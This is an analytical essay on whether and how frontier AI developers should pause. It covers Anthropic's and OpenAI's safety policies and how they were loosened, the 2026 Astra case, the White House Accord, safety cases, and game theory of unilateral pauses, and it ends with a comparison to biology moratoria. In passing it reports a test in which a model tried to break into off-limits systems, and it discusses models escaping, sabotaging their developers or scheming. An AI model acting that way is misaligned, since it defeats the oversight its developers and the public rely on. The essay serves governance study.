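Someone also has to decide whether it is safe to continue. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers this harder than ordering a halt. Under an international agreement, inspectors would have to evaluate new systems, and countries might have to share algorithms they want to keep secret. Negotiators could agree on a halt first and leave the approval process for later, but Carlsmith warns that they might need that process soon because research into better algorithms is hard to monitor. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement's control becomes more dangerous, and the halt may not last.

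Lifland would make the restart depend on diplomacy. American companies would pause AI research as soon as possible while their government tried hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This condition is clearer than "when it is safe", but someone still has to judge when the talks have failed, and each month of talks shortens the American lead.

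A company that pauses alone can plan its restart on a smaller scale. It can delay its largest training run until it has results from smaller ones, as OpenAI did in August 2026. It can also announce before the pause the maximum size of its first training run afterwards.

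## Making a promise to stop hold under competition

A developer can promise to stop at a certain point, but it usually keeps the power to change that promise. Anthropic had made the clearest promise of this kind but withdrew it in February 2026, before the promise had ever required a halt. OpenAI's promise was triggered that August and delayed parts of one model's development for several weeks. The leading laboratories made no promise in response to the best-known public demand for a pause, in 2023.

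### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with technologies that could threaten humanity, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If they did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a pause. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue.

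The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three DeepMind researchers, according to The Decoder. The letter eventually received 31,810 signatures, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

No leading laboratory announced a pause in the next six months. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

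Few of these projects would have broken the proposed rule. Claude 2 and Llama 2 were weaker than GPT-4, so their developers could have trained them during the pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI was therefore doing roughly what the letter's signatories demanded, but for its own reasons and without promising anything. Gemini is the most likely exception, since Google later reported that the largest version outscored GPT-4 on most tests. A limit set just above the leader's newest model restricts hardly any developers at first, and six months was too short for that to change much.

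The letter did not bring about a pause, but it probably helped put the subject on governments' agendas. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act cited it when they called for a world summit on AI. Britain held one that November, though ChatGPT's success might have led to a summit anyway. In 2025 the institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Instead of having a fixed term, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe to develop and the public strongly supports developing it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

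### Anthropic's first promise

On 19 September 2023, three days before the proposed six-month pause would have ended, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised to stop if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, rather than to stop on a set date.

The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic would test its models regularly as they improved. If a model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply the safeguards of the next level. If those safeguards were not ready, it had to wait. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail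 but left the fourth and later ones largely undefined.

The promise never caused a halt, but it had some effect. Anthropic built classifiers to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and activated the policy's third safety level in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed staff to finish this work because they knew a launch depended on it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that such policies also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

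But Anthropic had begun to loosen the terms well before 2026, as the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows:

- In October 2024, the ability to survive and copy itself without human help stopped being an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It became a reason to run more tests. The company also allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three.
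- In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before it developed models at the level below.
- On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that third-level security had to stop. The company activated that level eight days later.

Anthropic gave reasons for these changes. For the last one, it argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, not a few employees stealing the model. That is plausible, and the company tightened other terms, for example by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Still, the timing of the May change shows how easily a company can revise a standard just before it has to meet it.

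### What the 2026 revision removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the company's general commitment to stop when safeguards were not ready. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

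One reason was that the tests had not given clear answers. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company also said that the US government had moved slowly on safety, and that some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for a single company to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

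The remaining reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

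The revised policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end this delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

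The industry was in a situation between these, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. In that case, the policy requires no delay. The second condition is also hard to meet because it covers every relevant competitor. If each of five rivals independently had a 90 per cent chance of qualifying, the chance that all five would qualify is 59 per cent. The version that Anthropic published in July 2026, after three smaller revisions, kept the appendix on competitors.

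Since October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's old policy had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic was therefore not quite right to say that the policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy changed the default from stopping unless a rival's recklessness made that pointless to continuing unless Anthropic can show that it is well ahead or that everyone else is careful. No rival had yet forced the choice, so Anthropic could have kept the old default and relied on the footnote if needed.

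Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises from AI companies worthless. Anthropic could instead have defined the policy's fourth and fifth levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than making it meaningless, but either way the company no longer has to stop.

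### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added its own exception to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies when a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to back this up.

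Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the shorter version in OpenAI's announcement, where OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system. The next sentence of the announcement listed most of the conditions for such an adjustment. But the announcement mentioned only a rival releasing such a system, while the framework also covers a rival developing one.

The exact wording of a promise to stop matters most when a company knows little about its rivals. This is common because companies keep their best models and many of their safeguards secret.

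| Promise | Wording | If the company knows too little about its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | It must stop if its safeguards are not ready |
| Anthropic, 2026, in the two situations above | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | It need not delay |
| OpenAI, 2025, at the Critical level | "halt further development" | It must stop until it has specified adequate safeguards |
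| OpenAI, 2025, clause about rivals | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | It may not lower them |

On paper, then, OpenAI's much-criticised clause is stricter than Anthropic's present policy, because it requires proof before the company can relax.

The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, a second, equally capable unprotected model adds little danger. But each company's model might separately escape or sabotage its developer, so each one adds risk. If each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of five does so is 4.9 per cent. A rival's carelessness would therefore be a poor reason for OpenAI to relax its own containment.

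### When OpenAI's promise came due

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capability in Astra. Axios reported that by 18 August the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far.

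OpenAI never halted all work on Astra, and on 28 August it restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had paused. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally placed Astra at the Critical level, the first model to reach it, and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. The company therefore confirmed that its strictest duty applied only after deciding that it had met that duty.

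The delay was genuine despite that order of events. The framework required extra safeguards even for models that OpenAI only expected to reach the Critical level, and the company acted within a day of its first conclusion. Its tests also showed improvement. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to get into off-limits systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

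The promise therefore led to several weeks of useful repairs. OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and decided that Astra had passed, so the case provides little evidence of what the company would do if the repairs took a year.

### Why these promises weaken

A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold can always conclude that it has not, or that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI and Anthropic have checks that are better than none, but all of them are inside the company. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. An internal safety group gives advice but, under the company's framework, cannot block a decision by refusing to take part. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after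 consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members may not own shares in the company.

Evidence rarely settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. Dangerous capabilities develop gradually, tests measure them indirectly, and a stronger model may arrive before the best experiment is finished. Both companies have sometimes responded with caution. Anthropic applied its third-level safeguards when it was unsure whether it needed them, and OpenAI acted on Astra before it was certain. A company can accept this kind of caution when the safeguard is a filter that blocks some harmless requests, but when the only adequate safeguard is to stop, any doubt about the evidence becomes a reason to continue.

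The cost of keeping the promise also rises until the company has to stop. Promising in 2023 to stop at some future level of danger cost Anthropic almost nothing. In February 2026 the company said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year and had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At that growth rate, delaying a new product by a month put over 200 times as much revenue at risk when Anthropic withdrew the promise as when it made it. A model dangerous enough to trigger the promise is also likely to be the company's most valuable yet, and rivals may be weeks from matching it.

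The same pressure affects the safety work that a promise is supposed to force. If staff expect management to relax a deadline, they have less reason to meet it. Anthropic's third level worked as a deadline partly because staff believed a launch depended on meeting it.

### Whether safety cases would stop a dangerous model

OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would replace fixed thresholds with safety cases. Anthropic's new policy similarly calls for a "strong argument" that risks are contained instead of listing the controls each future level needs. In the version that Westover criticised on 30 November, outside auditors can halt development if they find the argument unconvincing.

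Westover's warning about braking near a cliff depends on auditors being able to tell where the edge is, which Westover doubts. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without agreed principles, under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover therefore expects them to approve dangerous models, so that companies carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Regulators could also favour one company over another, because a complicated argument leaves so much room for interpretation.

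Companies might respond by revealing less. If releasing a model or testing it on tasks where it might misbehave could trigger a halt, a developer has a reason to avoid both. The public would then know less about the most capable models.

In principle, a safety case requires the developer to prove that its model is safe. If no developer can yet do so, auditors who applied the rule strictly would stop every model capable of great harm, which would amount to a ban. Westover lists an excessively long halt among the scheme's lesser risks, but predicts that pressure on auditors will lead them to let models through when the evidence is inconclusive. The record so far gives this prediction some support. When Anthropic could no longer show that its models' biological risk was low, it added safeguards and continued. But Anthropic was judging itself, and no outside auditor has yet had the power to stop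 a frontier developer, so nobody knows how one would behave.

A defender of safety cases can reply that choosing any pace requires some judgement of risk. Westover accepts that risk assessment matters, and thinks a competent organisation would ideally decide at every moment which research was safe to do. Because companies and lawmakers are unlikely to agree on that, Westover proposes simpler limits in the meantime. One would bar models from AI research until they are six months old. Another would ban using any model made after January 2026 for such research. A third would cap the computing power used for it at 10 per cent of its level at the end of 2026, or at zero.

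Setting these limits also requires judging risk, because somebody has to choose six months over two, or 10 per cent over zero, and decide when to lift the limit. But a legislature could choose a waiting period once, in advance, while auditors of safety cases would have to decide again for each model, with a finished product waiting. Westover also thinks the break-ins and security failures of 2026 already show that development at full speed is unsafe. A government could act on that evidence now and later, when the methods are better, use safety cases to decide which work may resume.

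### The White House Accord

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an external auditor should both check these controls. An independent board committee should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

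It originally had no deadlines either. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

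These promises are easier to check than Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds, because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day. They also require little of a company, because the published terms don't oblige it to stop if the auditor finds a serious fault, and it hires its own auditor. If a company missed the December deadline, outsiders would have good reason to distrust its more demanding promises, but meeting the deadline would be weak evidence that it would give up months of training. The January standards will be more informative if they list findings that require a halt and specify who can order one.

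### The statement against Anthropic and the company's defence

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while trying to be the first to build it. The organisers cited the February revision as part of their case, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within six days.

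The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Both groups can object to a company that does not act on its own warnings, but the first may want it to slow down and the second may want it to stop issuing warnings. The statement is therefore better evidence of damage to Anthropic's reputation than of support for a pause. It came while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, when its reputation mattered more than usual. Twelve days later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay and its 14-day waiting period. The statement may have added to the pressure, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

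Criticism of this kind is almost the only penalty for dropping a voluntary promise. It may also lead executives to promise less, because a company that makes a strong promise and withdraws it can look worse than one that never promised anything.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that a promise binding only careful companies may leave the frontier to careless ones, a concern that also motivates the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. It also cites its "race to the top" in safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, and points out that a company can set an example from second place.

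The defence is strongest against an open-ended promise to stop. If Anthropic had halted for a year, several rivals would have passed it, perhaps including some with far weaker safeguards. The defence is weaker against a promise to stop for a month or two, because the company most likely to take the lead during such a pause in 2026 was OpenAI, which had a similar safety policy and stopped its own training twice that year. Anthropic could have kept a duty to stop for as long as its lead lasted without letting a rival overtake it. Its policy now contains such a duty, but only for highly capable models and only when the evidence of a lead is clear. Whether a company should sometimes stop even if that means losing its lead is a separate question.

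### Terms that are harder to drop

Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a revision on the day it takes effect. If the policy had required six months' notice for any loosening, and none for tightening, third-level security would have had to cover sophisticated insiders until November 2025, and the duty to pause would have lasted until late August 2026. That duty would have covered the July models that METR thought might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The drawback is that a company would have to wait longer to loosen mistaken rules, including those that waste effort without improving safety.

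A promise can also let an outside evaluator decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is the decision a company is least fit to make. The company would still choose how to respond, within the terms it had set. The promise would need to cover cases where the evaluator cannot tell. Stopping is the safest default, but a company is more likely to honour a smaller first step, such as keeping the model out of AI research for 60 days while testing continues.

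Exceptions for competition need the same care. OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm a rival's conduct and announce any change. A stricter version would have the outside evaluator confirm the conduct instead. It could also limit the exception to dangers that the rival's model has already made widespread, so that a company could not use a rival's poor filters to excuse its own poor containment. A board could still withdraw a promise with all these terms, but it would have to announce the decision months in advance, giving governments, customers and its own staff time to object.

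## Stopping alone in the hope that others follow

A company that doubts its rivals' promises can stop first, explain why, and hope they follow. On 31 October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander urged careful companies to keep their lead and use it later. This started a long argument in November among writers on AI safety about whether such companies should stop first.

### Saving the lead for the end

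In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticised a view he called SURA, after its advice to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. As he describes it, a company that takes the dangers of AI seriously must stop even if it expects its competitors to keep racing. Its employees, including those who work on alignment, should resign. A country that takes the dangers seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to keep racing. Alexander's main complaint is that the view includes no plan for what to do if the race continues.

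He isn't against pausing. He had complained in *Open Thread 427* that spring that debates about a pause rarely got past critics' false claim that it had to be unilateral. His first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last decades. People would use the time to research alignment or ways of raising human intelligence, or to make the pause strong enough to last indefinitely.

Plan C is Alexander's fallback if governments can't agree on a global pause in time. The careful companies stay as far ahead as they can until they are on the brink of superintelligence. They then pause together and work on alignment for as long as their joint lead over the leading careless company lasts. Just before that company catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Pausing this late lets researchers work with the most advanced models. Alexander calls the plan dangerous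 but finds it hard to think of a better one without a global pause.

Stopping now would shorten the lead that Plan C depends on. If two careful companies are six months ahead of the next developer and stop now for four months while the race goes on, they will have only two months left to use at the end, when they would learn the most from their models. Resignations would also weaken Plan C, because it needs strong alignment teams inside the leading companies.

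Decker agrees with Alexander in an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. The essay includes a promise that the sponsor did not influence its views. Decker argues that careful companies need both a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. Decker also thinks that advocates lose credibility when they say no decent person would work at an AI company, and that executives will then treat every warning as a ploy, much as an army would distrust a ceasefire request from an enemy caught off balance.

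Decker's other objection is that a pause until researchers have solved alignment would never end. People will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, so they can never be certain that none of them is scheming. This is a good argument against requiring certainty before restarting, but a pause can end for other reasons.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Three days later, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea, and proposed a stronger one. In his version, a leading company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. If others did not follow, the company would resume training.

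The company would define the pause itself. Irving thinks this makes a lone pause much easier to arrange than a coordinated one, because the company can fit the pause to its existing teams and disrupt less of its other work. The company would also offer to work with other companies and countries on a stronger shared definition.

This version addresses much of Alexander's complaint because it includes a plan for what to do if the race continues. The company loses only the part of its lead that it spends waiting. If Anthropic was two months ahead of OpenAI, a complete six-week stop would have cut its lead to about 0.6 months. But Anthropic's actual six-week delay covered only pretraining, and in Lifland's simulation, it set the company back by two or three days of progress.

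Irving's pause could bring about Alexander's second choice. If the other careful companies follow, they will have agreed to pause together, as under Plan C, but earlier. Irving and Alexander would then disagree about when to use the joint lead and whether one company has to pause first.

### Two kinds of race

A lone pause can work only if rivals would rather stop than race once somebody else has stopped. Two small tables show when this is true and when it isn't. Companies A and B each choose whether to stop or race. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at first.

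In the first race, each company does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If A stops, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If A races, B gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. B therefore races either way, and A's pause only lowers A's result from 1 to 0. Both would be better off if both stopped, but neither can make that happen by stopping first.

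In the second race, each company prefers to stop if the other stops:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Economists call this an assurance game. The only change is that each company now prefers stopping together to winning against a rival that has stopped, perhaps because it fears losing control of what it would build. Both companies may still race, because the worst result for either is to stop while the other races. But if A stops and B can see it, B gets 4 by stopping and 3 by racing, so B stops too.

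A usually doesn't know which table describes B's preferences. Suppose A's are those in the second table, and let *q* be the chance that B's are too. If both keep racing, A gets 1. If A stops for good, it gets 4 when B follows and 0 when B doesn't, or 4*q* on average. Stopping is worthwhile if *q* is above 25 per cent.

Irving's version lowers that threshold, because A resumes if B doesn't follow. If a failed pause costs A an amount *c*, pausing is worthwhile when

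*q* > *c* / (3 + *c*)

For a permanent stop, *c* is 1. If resuming early cuts the loss to 0.1, A needs only about a 3 per cent chance that B will follow.

However, reducing what A loses by pausing can also make B less likely to follow. If B expects A to resume in six weeks whatever happens, B can keep working until the pause ends. B has a reason to stop only if it believes A will stay stopped for as long as B does. A should therefore set a deadline for others to join and promise to continue the pause if they do.

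### Promising to stop if others do

A company might try to avoid the risk of going first by promising to stop once its rivals do. Irving doubts that this is an easier promise to make than one to stop alone, because the company would have to act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence" about others rather than on its own decision. He points out that companies don't usually act on evidence of that kind.

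OpenAI's pauses show how hard that evidence would be to judge. In August, the company stopped four kinds of work, each with a different condition for resuming, while smaller training runs continued. If Anthropic had promised to stop when OpenAI did, its lawyers could have argued either way about whether the promise applied. In September, OpenAI resumed work six days after announcing a pause, perhaps before a rival could have confirmed that work had stopped. Anthropic's current safety policy has a similar weakness because its duties to delay depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors.

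The wording of a conditional promise to stop also matters. If two companies each promise to stop after the other has stopped, both can keep their promises and race forever. If each promises to stop as soon as the other makes the same promise, both must stop once the second has promised. They still need to agree on what counts as stopping and how to verify it.

Companies could find out more about each other before anyone takes a risk. Each chief executive could tell a trusted go-between, in confidence, whether they would discuss a joint pause. The go-between would reveal the answers only if at least two said yes, so nobody would look weak by asking. Agreeing to talk would not mean that a company was willing to pause.

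Lifland's plan for the United States to pause first, and resume only if talks with China fail, applies Irving's approach to countries. Pausing before the talks would also show China that the United States was serious. The talks would give clearer evidence of whether China would follow than a company gets from a rival's training schedule, because Chinese negotiators would have to accept or reject actual terms.

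### Whether careful companies should race at all

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he points out that careful companies would have to race now to have a lead to use later. He finds the plan functionally almost identical to an openly nationalist call to win the AI race, though very different in tone. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build a dangerous technology quickly so that the bad side doesn't get it first.

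In the 2010s, Alexander defended the principle that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He also called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C violates Alexander's own principle because a Chinese developer that trusted itself more than it trusted Anthropic could follow the same plan, and each side's preparations would give the other a reason to hurry.

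Alexander answered that he had repeatedly put a mutual pause first. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of this reply. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but doesn't think the better side should then surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop defending itself, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

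Pace prefers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government and a second group arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. This comparison assumes that the government can stop both groups, but Alexander asks what to do when nobody can. In another of Pace's examples, which doesn't need that assumption, an employee works on AI safety at a company that decides to build a doomsday device because it thinks its people are more upstanding than a competitor's. Pace asks whether the employee should stay or quit.

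The analogies differ in whether a careful developer protects people or endangers them. A country's nuclear weapons can deter an enemy without anyone using them. A company that builds superintelligence might lose control of it even with good intentions, so a second developer adds another chance of disaster. Alexander's comparison fits better if the main danger is that a hostile government gets powerful AI first, while Pace's fits better if it is that an AI escapes its developer's control.

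Whether stopping alone lowers the risk also depends on how much safer the careful company is than its rival. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if the careful company finishes first, 40 per cent if a careless one does and 5 per cent after a global pause. If the careful company stops for good, either it sets off a global pause or the careless company wins. Stopping then lowers the risk only if it has more than a 57 per cent chance of setting off the pause. But if alignment is so hard that the first two figures are 80 and 90 per cent, a 12 per cent chance is enough. People who think Plan C is nearly hopeless therefore have much less to lose by stopping.

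Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is unsure how hopeless this approach is. He agrees a global pause probably won't happen, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also doubts that calls to stop damage Plan C. Extreme calls might, but he expects reasonable ones to help both plans on balance. For example, public fear of superintelligence might make it harder for companies to cut short their alignment work at the end.

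Plan C also depends on companies stopping when their next step is most valuable and their rivals are closest. Companies have tended to weaken their promises to stop as that point approached. A company that had already paused voluntarily would at least have some practice, which Lifland counts among the benefits of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. An early pause of only a few days could therefore make Plan C more likely to work, but a long one could use up the lead that the plan needs.

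### How rivals behaved in 2026

In both tables, companies would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced, so they might call for a common slowdown in either case. Altman, Musk and Hassabis's support for Amodei's September essay therefore doesn't show which table is closer to the truth. Companies' behavior after a rival has stopped is much better evidence.

The September essay could not provide that evidence, because Anthropic had not paused. OpenAI was the first to stop, and Anthropic kept developing new models. Anthropic's staff gained access to Model 4, its most capable model so far, in late September, at about the time of OpenAI's second pause. This seems to resemble the first table only weakly. OpenAI had stopped to repair its own faults, had not asked anyone to join it, and was working again within days, so rivals had little reason to treat its pause as an invitation to stop too.

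Google and SpaceX signed the White House accord along with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down. New models kept appearing, and by December the public rankings included Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model OpenAI had withheld in September. In China, Moonshot AI had moved from Kimi K3, which outsiders were testing in July, to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers may have trained some of these models before the September essay, so the releases are poor evidence about any one company's decision. But they suggest that the endorsements had not led to a general slowdown.

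Anthropic's announcement of 30 November was a better test, because the company delayed a training run without an incident to repair. On the same day, Altman and Brockman offered to cooperate by publishing suggestions for shared safety standards. Such standards could matter more than a matching delay, but the offer did not commit OpenAI to postponing a run. Only a few days have passed, so it is too soon to judge the response. If OpenAI or Google postpones an already scheduled run and gives Anthropic's delay as a reason, that will be strong evidence for the second table.

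Bessent's claim that China won't pause is a prediction that no American pause has been long or broad enough to test. A short delay at one American company gives Chinese developers little reason to stop, since they would still be behind OpenAI and Google.

Earlier cases suggest that rivals copy restraint when it requires little sacrifice. After Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May, when promising to stop at some future threshold meant giving up little. In 2019, Connor Leahy decided against releasing a copy of GPT-2 after talking to OpenAI, though two students at Brown University released theirs. When restraint meant giving up a large market, it spread less easily. OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Google and Anthropic were holding back their chatbots, and released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic restricted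 Mythos Preview. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

On this evidence, the second table describes small sacrifices better than large ones. That could change if companies feared their own next models more, because winning alone would be worth less to them. A company that pauses should therefore publish the evidence that alarmed it, in as much detail as it safely can, so that rivals can look for the same problem in their own models. A vague statement about safety would leave them guessing why it paused.

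### When rivals doubt the motive

Amodei's call for a slowdown immediately drew suspicion. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, raising the possibility of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the proposal was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat".

Sacks's dare was a reasonable test. A company that wants rules only to restrain its competitors gains little by stopping alone, because they can carry on and may take its customers. The more a company gives up by pausing, the harder it is to dismiss the pause as a tactic. Anthropic's six-week delay was therefore a weak signal, since the company probably lost only a few days of research.

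Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he described Amodei's proposal as slowing to about 50 when the driver needed to stop. When Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period, Häggström revised the figure to 85. A step that small may persuade neither people who want a pause, who see little change, nor competitors, who see no sacrifice they would need to match.

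Anthropic's planned share sale makes its motives harder to judge. A company about to sell shares benefits from looking responsible, and perhaps from suggesting that its next model is powerful enough to worry its makers. But investors also pay for expected growth, which a long halt would threaten. A six-week delay with all existing products still on sale could reflect sincere concern, marketing or both. A six-month halt just before the share sale would be much less likely to be marketing.

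Some people also worry that a freeze across the industry would entrench the largest companies. That depends on what the freeze limits. Suppose one company has a million chips and another has 100,000. If a rule lets each use 15 per cent of its chips for capabilities research, the larger company can use 150,000 and the smaller one 15,000. The smaller company can no longer catch up by devoting a greater share of its chips to research. A ceiling on how capable models may become would have the opposite effect, because companies behind the leader could keep advancing until they reached it.

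A leading company that pauses alone gives smaller companies a chance to catch up and win its customers, so it can hardly be trying to hold them back. But its motives become suspect when it asks the government to make everyone else pause too. Its rivals will then want to know whether it is still ahead and whether the proposed limits would keep it there.

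## Replacing improvised pauses with rules

A company that pauses alone has to guess what its rivals will do. A rule that binds them all removes much of that guesswork, but whoever writes it must decide in advance what it covers, how to check compliance and when it ends. Biologists faced the same choices twice, when they stopped a line of research for fear of causing an epidemic and later replaced the pause with rules.

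### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of recombinant DNA experiment. One could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside cells. A second pause, on gain-of-function research, began in October 2014 after US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu. In gain-of-function research, scientists make a virus more dangerous or more contagious to study it.

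| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two types of experiment | US government funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| Who had to stop | The few laboratories in the world able to do the work | 21 funded projects, 10 of which later received exceptions |
| Who could enforce it | Nobody, though colleagues, journals and funders could shun an offender | The National Institutes of Health (NIH), by withholding money |
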